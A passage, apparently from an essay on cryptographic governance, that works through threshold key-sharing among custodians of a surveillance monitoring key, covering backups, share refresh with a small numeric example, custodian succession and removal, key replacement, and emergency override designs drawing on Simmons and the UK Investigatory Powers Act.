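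Unlike the association's remedy, the Swiss one did not make collusion easier. The cryptographers lowered their threshold, whereas the cantons still required both passwords and gave one group another copy of its own password. Neither group can decrypt the votes without the other, although a thief now has one more copy to look for. For the monitoring key, each custodian should therefore keep a backup in a second building, under the control of a different member of its own staff, before anyone considers lowering the threshold.

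Regular tests would also help. The cantons decrypt a test ballot box when they prepare a vote, but that cannot show that the passwords will still be readable weeks later. Basel reported its problem only three days before the referendum. The five custodians could each use their shares every month to sign a harmless message. Any custodian who failed would have to repair or replace its share before anyone needed it, and one who had recently passed could not easily disguise a refusal by claiming to have lost the share.

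### Replacing a custodian

When a custodian leaves, the others can issue a share to its successor without reassembling the key. In the toy scheme, custodians 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 10, 2 and 5. The first two can recover the key, 7, by doubling 10 and subtracting 2, modulo 11. Suppose custodian 3 retires.

Custodian 1 draws a random line that starts at its own share, say 10 + 5x, and custodian 2 does the same with 2 + 2x. Each sends the newcomer its line's value at x = 3, which is 3 (25 modulo 11) for custodian 1 and 8 for custodian 2. The newcomer doubles the 3 and subtracts the 8 to get its new share, −2, or 9 modulo 11. Custodians 1 and 2 exchange values in the same way and end up with 4 and 1. The three new shares lie on the line 7 + 8x, so the key has not changed. Nobody has revealed an old share.

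The retired custodian may have kept its old share of 5. If it combines this with custodian 1's new share of 4, it gets 9, which is the wrong key. But if custodian 1 also kept its old share of 10, the two can combine their old shares to recover the correct key, 7. Every custodian must therefore erase its old share, but none can prove to the others that it kept no copy.

New shares are enough for an ordinary retirement. If the custodians suspect that someone has captured three of them, they need a new key. The monitoring software must then accept the new public key and reject the old one. Whoever can make that change controls the scheme. If the ministry can install a public key by itself, it can install its own and bypass the custodians.

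The software could require the old key to sign the new one, but then three captured custodians could hand control of the scheme to their friends and permanently shut out the two honest ones. If too many shares were lost, nobody could sign a new key. It might be better for the old key's signature to take effect only after a public delay, during which any custodian could ask a court to stop the change. If the old key were lost or captured, a court and a large parliamentary majority could together authorise a new one. This recovery route is also dangerous, so it should be harder to use than the ordinary one.

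The power to choose successors can undo the design more quietly. Suppose the law requires approval from O or C, and F is an ally that never refuses. A minister who can fill C's seat with a friendly charity then has G, C and F, which is enough to satisfy the access rule. This requires no collusion among the custodians and no change to the rule parliament passed.

Different bodies should therefore fill the different seats. The judges, for example, can choose one of their own. The foreign state's seat is harder, since a government could in effect choose a new custodian by ending the agreement and signing another with a friendlier country. Parliament could require a large majority for that change. Letting the remaining custodians choose would keep the ministry out, but a group that picks its own members can gradually come to think alike.

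Removing a captured custodian against its will needs still more care, because a ministry could accuse any stubborn custodian of having been captured. An independent court should decide whether to remove the custodian, based on published evidence. The seat should stay empty in the meantime, with the number of required approvals unchanged, so the ministry gains nothing by making the accusation. Nobody should be able to replace a custodian while a request is pending.

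### Emergencies

Suppose the police learn at two in the morning that an attack is planned for noon, and the ministry wants phone-location data from one city. Many such cases can be handled without an emergency override if each custodian has a deputy on call and the law requires an answer within a few hours. An override adds a second way to use the key, and a dishonest ministry will prefer it if it is easier than the ordinary way.

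Simmons designed a scheme for military emergencies. He described a missile battery with twelve officers who normally cannot launch without a code from their commander. An enemy might destroy the headquarters before the commander could send the code, so Simmons wanted the officers to receive shares in advance that would reveal nothing about the code, even if all twelve officers combined them. In a crisis, the commander would send one more piece of information, after which any two officers could launch.

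Nested sharing can achieve this. The code is the sum of two numbers. The commander keeps one and shares the other among the officers so that any two of them can recover it. Simmons also wanted the commander to be able to take the power back. After an emergency, the launch code has to change because the officers may have worked out the old one. It could change automatically every day, or the missile's controller could move to the next code on a stored list and return proof that it had done so.

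The monitoring system could have a separate emergency key that works in a similar way. Any two of the five custodians could use it, provided one of them was O or C, but only after someone outside the ministry had activated it. In Simmons's example, the commander could be trusted to decide when an emergency had begun because the scheme existed to carry out the commander's orders. Here the scheme exists to restrain the ministry, so a senior court would be a better choice to make that decision. The software should accept orders signed with this key only if they are limited to one city and 72 hours, and it should end them automatically.

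British law lets the government act first. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue an urgent interception warrant without a judge's approval, but a judicial commissioner must review it by the end of the third working day after it was issued. If the commissioner refuses to approve the warrant, it ends, and the commissioner can order the destruction of the material obtained under it. This is faster than asking two custodians, because only the minister has to be available. But the intrusion happens before anyone independent reviews it, and officials may remember what they learned even if the material is destroyed.

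The ministry could get around a time limit by repeatedly declaring new emergencies. For example, 122 consecutive 72-hour orders would cover a year. Extending an emergency order, or issuing another on the same facts, should therefore need approval under the ordinary rule. The ministry should also have to delete the data if the custodians later refuse, and publish how often it has used the override.
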